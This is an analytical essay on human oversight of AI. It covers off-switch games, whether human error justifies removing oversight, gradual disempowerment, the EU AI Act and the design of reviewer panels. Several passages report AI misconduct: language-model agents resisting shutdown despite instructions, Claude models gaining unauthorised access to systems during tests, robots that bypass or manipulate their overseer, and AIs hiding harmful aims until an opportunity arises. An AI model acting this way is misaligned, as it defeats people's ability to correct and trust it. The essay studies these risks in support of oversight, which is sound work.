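Even a perfectly rational human may lack information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a human knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and a robot knows whether a file-deletion program suits the old system or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running a program that suits the system is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Running a new-system program on the old system crashes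 it, which is worth −5, and an old-system program fails harmlessly on the new system, which is worth −1.

If the robot always asks but can't tell her which program it has, she should approve only on the new system, for an average of 1. If it runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one, the average is 1.75. So a robot that shares her goals should sometimes act without asking her. If it could tell her which program it had, it could always ask, and the average would be 2. However, Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, or letting the robot tell her a little more, sometimes makes the robot defer less. When a robot does act without asking, she also can't easily tell whether it has a good reason or is wrongly confident.

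Several AI agents can fail to defer to a human when they act together, even if each would defer alone. Agrawal and colleagues describe two agents that each control an advertising campaign, with one manager who can stop either. If both campaigns run, they share a budget. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. An agent acting alone would ask the manager, because asking is worth 0.49, but when there are two, both launch without asking. If an agent waits, the manager might run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to be harmful, and it can prevent that by launching its own. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values, but the result can fail if the value differs even slightly from that sum.

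### What the models leave out

In the basic game, nothing the robot says affects the human's error rates. In practice, an AI agent often writes the proposal its overseer reads. If the robot could describe deletions so persuasively that the weaker human approved them all, asking her would be worth 4 instead of 3.7. So even a robot that shares her goals may gain by manipulating her if it distrusts her judgement. It would appear to defer, because it would leave the switch alone and she would approve every deletion. Garber and colleagues cite related work in which an AI with the same goals as a human has an incentive to tamper with what the human observes.

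For this reason, people need more from such a machine than a willingness to shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) recounts that Nate Soares and colleagues also required a "corrigible" machine not to manipulate or deceive its programmers, to tend to repair broken safety measures, and to preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes.

These games also have only one human, whose preferences define a good result. In practice, the person with the switch may not be the one at risk. A bank employee who approves an AI's decision to refuse a loan doesn't bear the applicant's loss. When the people involved want different things, designers must decide whose preferences the robot should serve and who can stop it. Agrawal and colleagues leave games with several humans to future work and expect them to be harder.

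The most important assumption is that the robot shares the human's payoff. Suppose it instead gets 10 for deleting the folder, whether or not the deletion harms her. Acting then earns it 10, while asking a perfectly rational human earns it an average of only 9, because she would stop it one time in ten. It therefore bypasses her. Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on language models resisted shutdown in order to finish a task, in some cases despite explicit instructions to allow it. More uncertainty about human preferences wouldn't restrain a machine that doesn't act on those preferences, so its developers would have to change its goals or build a switch that works without its cooperation.

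## Whether human error defeats the case for human oversight

A machine that defers to people is useful only if people want to keep the power to stop it. If radiologists miss bleeds, tire by the afternoon and overrule correct findings, a hospital might ask why it still pays them to check software that makes fewer mistakes than they do.

### The argument from error

The case for dropping the check has four steps:

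1. People err systematically.
2. AI errs less than people on a growing range of tasks.
3. The only justification for human oversight is the errors it prevents.
4. Oversight should therefore shrink as AI improves.

The argument is most persuasive when one considers the people harmed by bad overrides. Suppose software misjudges 1 scan in 1,000. A radiologist who is better than most overseers catches 60% of its errors and wrongly overrides only 1% of its correct findings. In 10,000 scans, she corrects 6 errors and introduces about 100. Unless a missed error does at least 17 times as much harm as a false override, patients would be better off without her. If the software improves to 1 error in 10,000, that threshold rises to 167 times. She could override only when she is almost certain, but she would then catch fewer errors, and the hospital would be paying her mostly to agree with the software.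 Keeping her for the comfort of having a human involved would let some patients suffer.

Experiments on judgement support the first step, although people's error rates can change. Physicians, for example, made far fewer mistakes when they saw counts instead of percentages. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) argue that laws call for effective oversight without treating it as an ability people have to develop, and they want schools and professional training to teach it. They haven't tested whether such teaching raises catch rates. If the software made a tenth as many errors, people would catch fewer in total even if training doubled their catch rate.

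### What a record of accuracy leaves out

An AI's record shows how well it has handled certain kinds of cases, but it is weak evidence of the AI's aims. An AI with harmful aims, like a bookkeeper who plans to embezzle, may give the same answers as a sound AI until it has an opportunity worth taking.

Suppose a firm's staff make mistakes in 5% of 10,000 payments, an AI makes them in 0.1%, and each mistake costs $100. Switching to the AI cuts the expected loss from $50,000 to $1,000. But if there is a 1% chance that the AI has aims that will eventually cost the firm $10 million, the expected loss rises by $100,000. An overseer who would stop such a disaster half the time is worth $50,000 to the firm, while catching 60% of the AI's ordinary mistakes is worth only $600.

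Nobody can measure that 1% well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that a model's developers didn't intend. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

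In an outside assessment published in October by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing.

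If METR is right, the argument from error gets the trend backwards for this kind of risk, because the models' limited ability is the main protection against it. Each improvement in the models would then weaken that protection, even as their record on ordinary tasks gets better.

There is already evidence that capable models can pursue a task in harmful ways. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, and also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better test scores would not have revealed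 either of these faults in the models.

This objection applies much more to agents with broad abilities than to a program that only measures bleeds. It also doesn't show that ordinary review works, because a capable AI with harmful aims would act where its overseer was least likely to notice. Someone who approves almost every command offers little protection against such an AI.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

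Replacing many people with one model can reduce the average number of errors but make it more likely that many occur at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each receive a scan of the same unusual kind. If each hospital has its own reviewer, and the reviewers err independently 5% of the time, about 50 hospitals will get it wrong. If all of them rely on one model with a 1% chance of misreading that kind of scan, the average falls to 10, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 get it wrong and a 99% chance that none do. With independent reviewers, the chance that more than 100 hospitals get it wrong is less than one in a billion.

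For scans, the model is still the better choice, because the total harm is roughly the sum of the harm to each patient. Shared errors matter more when damage grows faster than the number of mistakes, as when every bank sells the same asset on the same day. If damage equals the square of the number of mistakes, the reviewers cause about 2,550 units of damage on average (50² plus a variance of 47.5), and the model causes 10,000 (0.01 × 1,000²).

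The example exaggerates the difference between people and models. People's errors are far from independent. When David Eddy asked 100 doctors about a positive mammogram, 95 gave nearly the same wrong answer. A model's errors may depend on details that vary from one scan to the next, and its developer can correct a known fault in every copy at once. Organisations can also use several models so that their errors differ, although models trained on similar data may share some faults.

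Even poor reviewers can help reveal a shared fault. Suppose the model misreads all 1,000 scans, and the reviewer of each scan has a 20% chance of noticing. About 200 will object. If reviewers normally object to 7% of correct findings, the usual number would be about 70, so anyone counting objections would notice the increase. If they caught only 5% of errors and objected to 4% of correct findings, the number would rise only from 40 to 50, which could easily be chance.

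A reviewer whose overrides do more harm than good may therefore still help flag possible errors. A hospital could record her objections and ask a second person to check them before anyone changes a report. That would keep most of the benefit of her objections and avoid many of the bad overrides.

### Who decides what counts as correct

Whether a scan shows a bleed doesn't depend on what anyone wants, but for many other decisions, people first have to settle what the AI should aim at. A bank can train a model to predict who will repay a loan, and the model may do this better than every loan officer. But those predictions don't settle whether the bank should accept more defaults to support new businesses. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) describes how such choices can be hidden in technical definitions, as when need is defined as a predicted cost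 and merit as a score.

This doesn't show that every overseer is needed. The bank's directors can set the goal once a year without looking at individual loans. A critic could also point out that people choose goals badly, since merely rewording a disease problem changed which programme most of them preferred. An AI might be better than they are at working out what they would want after careful thought. But nobody can check its answer against anything like a surgeon's later finding, so people eventually have to say whether the AI understood them.

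The AI may have influenced their answer. Ji gives the example of a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the training valuable, while AI also changes the value of that training by automating the simpler work that junior programmers used to do.

### Reasons for oversight that don't rest on accuracy

Justifying oversight only by the errors it prevents leaves out at least three other reasons for it and neglects the long-term side of a fourth. These reasons differ in how much human error it would take to defeat them.

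Legitimacy depends on who makes a decision and by what right. An elected council may set a worse budget than a panel of experts would, but residents could still object if the panel took over. Legitimacy remains a reason for human oversight even when people make many errors, because voters don't lose the right to choose by choosing badly. It supports human control over laws, budgets and which decisions to give to AI. It gives little support for requiring the radiologist's signature, since nobody elected her and her signature gives patients no say.

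Accountability requires someone who can explain a decision and face the consequences. That person can make occasional mistakes, but must have a reasonable chance of avoiding them. If programmers catch only 5% of dangerous commands after a long session, punishing one of them for a command she missed is unfair and will probably not prevent the next miss. It may be better to hold accountable the executive who chose the system and set her workload, which doesn't require the executive to review any commands.

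Contestability means that people affected by a decision can challenge it and have it reviewed by someone with the power to change it. Ji argues that research on oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the AI, but that the central question is whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it.

Appeals can also make a fallible reviewer useful. Suppose an AI refuses 1,000 loans, 50 of them wrongly, and a reviewer reverses 60% of wrong refusals and 20% of right ones. If she reviews every refusal, she corrects 30 errors and makes 190 new ones. Now suppose she sees only appeals, and that half of the wrongly refused applicants appeal but only 5% of the others do. She receives about 73 cases, corrects 15 errors and makes about 10 new ones. Her judgement is no better, but the applicants have used what they know about themselves to select the cases for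 her. But some wronged applicants won't appeal. Those with little money or experience of institutions may be the least likely to, and they are also the people Ji thinks would be harmed most by a mistake.

Reversibility, the ability to undo a choice, is a reason for human oversight even if people are slow and often wrong, provided that they eventually notice a problem and can still act. Unlike the other three reasons, it concerns errors, but over years rather than case by case, so someone who cares only about accuracy should accept it too. It also requires keeping people who can do the work after a system is turned off. A hospital that has dismissed its radiologists can turn off its software, but it will have nobody to read the scans.

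These reasons do not always outweigh the harm from human error. A family whose child dies because a tired doctor overruled an AI's correct diagnosis may fairly say that no principle of accountability was worth it. The reasons also do not usually require a person to approve every output. An organisation can often address them better with a good appeals office, a named executive and enough trained staff to run things without the AI.

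### Oversight that protects the system

Some critics of human oversight think it can do harm even when nobody overrides the algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies help to legitimise flawed systems. For example, an agency might adopt an unreliable program for detecting benefit fraud and answer its critics by saying that an official reviews every accusation. If the official approves nearly all of them, the review deflects criticism of the program without protecting claimants.

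Green's evidence supports the first step of the argument from error, but he doesn't draw the argument's conclusion. Before agencies use an algorithm, he wants them to show that one is appropriate for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. An agency that couldn't do both would have to give up the program rather than remove the official.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person overseeing an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Public accounts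 focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

Both criticisms are strongest where the overseer has a title but little time, information or power. An organisation can ask itself whether it would still use the system if it had to announce that its overseers catch one error in ten. If it wouldn't, it is relying on its overseers for protection they don't provide.

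### Fallible people deciding to give up oversight

The argument from error also applies to the decision to stop overseeing AI, since people who judge badly may get that decision wrong too. They would make it using AI-written summaries, AI-run tests and perhaps an AI's own advice. Anthropic's risk report, for instance, includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. An AI's answer about whether people should trust it is weak evidence, because an AI with harmful aims would have good reason to give the same answer as a trustworthy one.

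Fallible people would make the decision to give up oversight, but this doesn't refute the argument for giving it up. A man with failing eyesight can rightly decide to stop driving by relying on an optician's measurements and his record of accidents. In the same way, people can find out that a formula predicts better than they do by counting correct predictions. Fallible people also make the decision to keep oversight, often because they are overconfident or want to keep their jobs, so human error can't count against giving up oversight without also counting against keeping it.

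The problem does show that a decision to delegate needs evidence that the usual errors can't easily distort, such as outcomes that an independent group has measured. It also shows the value of being able to reverse that decision. Suppose that giving a decision to an AI gains 1 unit a year for 30 years if people have judged the AI correctly, and loses 9 units a year if they haven't. If they can notice a mistake and take the decision back after two years, the mistake loses them 18 units. Delegating is then worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is below 30/48, or 62.5%. If they can never take the decision back, the mistake loses them 270 units, and the chance must be below 30/300, or 10%.

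Supporters of delegation can reply that waiting also does permanent harm. If an AI would save 1,000 lives a year, two more years of study would mean 2,000 deaths it could have prevented. That is a good reason to run trials quickly and to delegate in ways that people can undo. It justifies irrevocable delegation only if revocable delegation would save fewer lives, which is usually not the case.

### Sensible delegation that adds up to lost control

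Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without ever deciding to, even if no AI seeks power and every step looks reasonable to the person who takes it. Firms that insist on close human oversight would be slower and more expensive than firms that don't, so they would have to relax it or go out of business.

Choices that benefit each firm can leave all of them worse off. Suppose each of 100 firms gains 5 units by delegating its decisions to AI, but each firm that does so weakens people's hold on the economy, which takes 0.1 units from every firm, including itself. Delegating leaves a firm 4.9 units better off whatever the others do. If all 100 delegate, each gains 5 units and loses 10. No firm has misjudged its own interests, so better judgement within firms wouldn't prevent the result.

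More fundamentally, Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. People influence institutions openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. Workers receive about 60% of America's national income, and consumers account for about 70% of its spending. People have money to spend mainly because their work is useful to others. A government that depends on citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and taxes on AI profits paid for the state, that reason would weaken. Each institution could also make the others harder to correct, as when companies use their profits to influence the laws that might restrain them.

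In the milder version, people stay rich because they own shares or receive government payments, but they have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the severe version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues think aligning each AI with its developer's intentions would not be enough to prevent this, because the incentives of companies and states would still lead towards it.

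Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that the scenario treats people as too passive. It has many feedback loops that make things worse but none that slow the process, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that past technologies provoked strikes, laws and political movements, and that fear of AI could change events long before AI could run an economy. He cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through.

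Jedlička is right that the forecast should include resistance, and some has already appeared. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, recently cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". But Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and organise, and they answered that losing power in one area makes it harder for people to resist in another. Opposition could also fail, or lead to the serious conflict that Jedlička expects. His criticism gives reason to think a smooth loss of human control is less likely, but it doesn't show that people would end up in control.

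Another reply is that institutions can keep serving people they no longer depend on. Norway remained a democracy after oil made its government rich, but it already had strong democratic institutions when the oil arrived. That suggests safeguards are easier to build before governments and companies stop needing people's work.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leading AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human). In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely transfer authority to such systems. She cited people familiar with the company's internal discussions.

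Mills describes the argument from error. On this view, once AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, people have no good reason to keep control, and it may be wrong of them to do so. Supporters make a comparison with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the cars prove statistically safer. Mills also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". He has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

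Two executives at rival companies objected, though neither named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already criticised a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will replace people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* that he thinks people share this view because a takeover seems inevitable, not because they agree it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who fits that description. He said that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence arrived.

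Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. As Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which efficiency doesn't justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. According to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he thinks more autonomy on such tasks is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives. But he accepts that companies may need to limit how independently AI builds more powerful AI.

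Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (2026) notes that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei's criticism of the slogans. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks.

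Altman and Amodei agree more than their quarrel suggests. Each has called handing society or its government to AI a "terrible idea". Both also run companies that sell increasingly autonomous systems, and this commercial interest is a reason to discount what either says about the other.

Amodei's distinction between tasks and government marks roughly where the argument from error stops working. Researchers can compare drivers with software by counting crashes, because almost everyone agrees on what counts as one, but nobody has a similar measure of whether a tax system is just. Some decisions belong to both categories. An AI that decides which patients get a scarce treatment is completing a task and also deciding whose needs matter most. Many separate tasks could also add up to something like government, as Kulveit and colleagues worry.

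Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The January 2026 version of its constitution, the document that describes how it wants Claude to behave and why, gives reasons for this. Training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it, and people need to be able to find and correct these flaws. People also can't yet verify an AI's motives or reasoning well enough to know when its resistance would be justified. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to be trustworthy on the evidence that people have, even if Claude has better evidence. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong, but it should not deceive or sabotage its overseers. Anthropic acknowledges that this could prevent Claude from resisting when resistance would be good, and accepts that loss. It expects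 to give AI more autonomy as trust grows, but urges extreme caution about granting power that people could not take back.

These reasons don't require people to be better judges than Claude. When Claude's overseers disagree, the constitution gives Anthropic's official processes the final say because the company is legally responsible for Claude, not because it has any special wisdom. This argument from accountability holds even if Anthropic makes a good many mistakes. It is weaker as an argument from legitimacy, because most of the people Claude affects had no part in choosing Anthropic and cannot directly overrule it.

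## Organising oversight around human limits: law, institutions and AI assistance

Giving an official process the final say makes most sense if the process can do better than the fallible people in it. Aviation, auditing and the courts try to achieve this by having people check one another. An airliner has one pilot flying and another monitoring, outside auditors examine a company's accounts, and someone who loses in court can appeal to other judges.

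A second person doesn't help much if she depends on the first. The US National Transportation Safety Board studied 37 major airline accidents involving crew error in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). In 31 of them, someone had failed to monitor or challenge a mistake. The captain was usually flying, so the person who should have objected was usually a subordinate. Auditors can also depend on the people they check. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from selling it other services. Enron collapsed the next year, and in 2002 a new US law barred auditors from selling most such services to companies they audit.

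### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many medical devices and software that selects job applicants or assesses borrowers. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to:

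- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override what it proposes;
- stop it safely.

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the second check disproportionate. A false match could do some of its worst harm in these areas, for example by leading to a wrongful arrest.

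According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, arrange competent oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

### Can a law make people aware of a bias?

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the EU AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions one. They argue that the Act gives the duty to address automation bias to the wrong party, the provider, or at least to only one of the right parties. The company that makes a radiologist's software can put a warning on her screen, but the hospital decides that she will read eighty scans a day. Workload, training and accountability all affect automation bias, and the deployer, here the hospital, controls them. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Articles 14 and 26 together as requiring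 deployers to act too, although Article 26 doesn't mention the bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, a provider that decides a warning is enough should have to find out whether it works. It may not work, since telling people that advice came from an AI didn't reduce the advice's influence in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

It would also be hard to prove that a company had broken the rule. A careful radiologist can miss a bleed, so one wrong report with her signature doesn't prove automation bias. Recreating her work in an experiment would probably be too expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the logs for signs of inattention, such as reports signed within two seconds.

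Sometimes nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier work, a provider promises that its hiring software will select every group at no less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. The software picks 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women for interview, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's, though one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who accepts the list may have trusted the software too much, or she may have looked at the candidates and judged the list fair. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such ratios, so the provider's threshold can't determine which decision would have been unbiased.

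By naming only over-reliance, the Act may also encourage providers to build systems that people override too often. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate human error as long as power doesn't shift to machines. That choice could increase errors overall. If software misjudges 1 scan in 1,000, a warning about over-reliance that raised the rate at which a radiologist overrides correct results from 1% to 2% would add about 100 errors in 10,000 scans, and she could prevent at most 10 by correcting the software's mistakes.

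Article 14 also doesn't apply to some systems that only support a human's assessment, and providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. But people may follow a system that was only meant to support them. EU data protection law does more to address this problem. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender's final decision depends decisively on it. A bank could therefore comply with both articles of the AI Act and still be making what data protection law counts as automated decisions.

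Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, covering every relevant bias and binding both providers and deployers. This would keep the rules up to date, but companies could still argue about what the research shows. Measuring how many errors overseers catch would be more direct. Laux and Ruschemeier say such testing could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. Planting known errors for overseers to find might make the testing cheaper.

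### Later deadlines and newer proposals

The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the delay law in July. The National Law Review calls this the Act's first substantive amendment.

| High-risk AI | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, credit or policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
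| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use by these dates generally need to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also weakened companies' duty to train their staff. Companies previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

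Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A draft standard on human oversight appeared in August 2026, and DIN, Germany's standards body, invited comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft's contents list includes one section on automation bias and human factors and another on measures for deployers, so the draft covers at least some of what Laux and Ruschemeier thought the Act had neglected.

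The European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) 2025 guidance warns organisations against assumptions that make oversight fail, though it doesn't interpret the law. One assumption is that a system will refer cases it can't handle to a person. The EDPS points out that a system may have no mechanism for doing this, even if it registers high uncertainty. It recommends building one, so that a program assessing benefit claims, for example, would alert an official when a claimant's records contradict each other and pass the case to them. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is making the decisions and to design oversight on that basis.

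On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control over AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" for developers of the most advanced models, with four guardrails. First, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; second, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and fourth, AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

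These are aims for a negotiation, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first. Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

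In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Langer and colleagues set a stricter test than the right to step in. They argue that a person is an effective overseer if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Someone who has a seizure at the controls loses self-control, and probably also her power to act and her grasp of the situation. But the conditions are distinct, since a person can be alert and self-controlled and still lack useful knowledge or authority. How much power and knowledge she needs depends on the task.

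Oversight was weak when Britain's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had an external advisory group that could not change how the algorithm was applied, so the advisers lacked causal power. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement, so outside experts who might have found the faults lacked access. Nothing suggests that the advisers or outside experts were tired or unwilling, but the lack of causal power and access was enough to make the oversight ineffective.

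A university that uses an AI to mark 2,000 exam scripts could organise its oversight better. It could give two examiners the marking scheme and the AI's record on past exams, and have them mark 100 random scripts before they see the AI's marks. They would also re-mark the 150 scripts closest to the pass mark. These measures would give them epistemic access. They would also have causal power, because they could change any mark and stop the university from publishing the results. They would work in short sessions to protect their self-control, and the university would pay them by the hour rather than by the script so that they gain nothing by rushing.

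At ten minutes a script, this takes about 42 hours, compared with 333 hours for re-marking every script. The random sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one error if the AI mismarks 3% of scripts, but only a 63% chance if it mismarks 1%. Student appeals could reveal some of the remaining errors.

The workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* show why the university shouldn't ask its examiners to check everything quickly. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of two sets of 41 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check each one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases.

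Lacking the conditions for effective oversight can also change how responsible overseers feel. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people whose decision support left them no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had a choice, and saw a weaker causal link between their actions and a drone crash. Better information therefore isn't enough if the overseer can't act on it. An organisation that blames her anyway is using her as what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

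### A framework for whole organisations

The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues builds on the four conditions for an individual overseer to describe oversight across an organisation, which it divides into at least three layers. At the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects a faulty report before anyone treats the patient. At the systemic layer, developers look for patterns across many reports and retrain the software. At the compliance layer, an official enforces legal and contractual duties. Someone who finds a problem she can't fix can pass it to another layer.

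To monitor a system, overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must be able to act and have an intervention that is practical in the circumstances. Checking which of these conditions is unmet helps locate a failure. For example, if the radiologist's software never displays its confidence, she lacks relevant information, and concentrating harder won't show her which verdicts are doubtful.

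Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring case showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The case studies show that the template can expose gaps on paper, but not that organisations using it suffer less harm. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible when many AI agents interact, in which case people would have to set limits before the system runs.

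Adding a second overseer can fail to help if each leaves problems to the other. Suppose one person working alone catches 60% of errors. Two people who work just as hard, and can each stop a decision, catch 84% if their misses are independent. If each relies on the other and so catches only 35%, together they catch about 58%, slightly less than one person alone. Separate roles help. For example, one person could check the AI's facts and the other its reasoning, so that neither can assume her part has been done by the other.

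### Independent judgements, averages and votes

Groups do best when their members form opinions before hearing one another. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz et al., 2011), 144 students answered factual questions repeatedly. When students could see one another's estimates, the estimates became more alike but no more accurate as a group. Discussion can still help, though. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas et al., 2018), more than 5,000 people answered questions alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. An organisation can therefore collect separate judgements first and let people discuss them afterwards.

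Averaging works less well when people share an influence. If $n$ estimates each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If four independent insurance quotes each have a standard deviation of $3,000, their average has a standard deviation of $1,500. If the underwriters all saw the same AI quote first, and this produced a correlation of 0.5 between their quotes, the standard deviation of the average would be about $2,370. With a hundred underwriters and the same correlation, it would still be about $2,130.

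Shared influence can do more damage in a vote. If each of $n$ reviewers is right with probability $r$, their errors are independent and $n$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, r^k (1-r)^{n-k}$$

Suppose radiologists who read scans without the software's verdict are each right 70% of the time, including 70% of the time on scans the software gets wrong. If they see a wrong verdict first, each rejects it only 30% of the time.

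| Number of reviewers | Software's errors that the majority catches without seeing the verdict | Errors it catches after seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% |

Adding reviewers makes the results in the last column worse, because voting strengthens whichever answer most reviewers favour. If they had all copied the software, they would catch none of its errors, regardless of how many reviewers there were.

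A panel that rarely catches errors should therefore not decide by majority. If each of three reviewers catches 20% of errors and wrongly objects to 7% of correct answers, a majority catches about 10% of errors, while at least one reviewer objects to 49% of them. At least one also objects to about 20% of correct answers, so an objection should trigger a closer look rather than an automatic override. A blind panel's disagreement with the software should also trigger a closer look, since the majority of five radiologists in the table would disagree with 16% of the software's correct verdicts.

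### Critiques and debates between models

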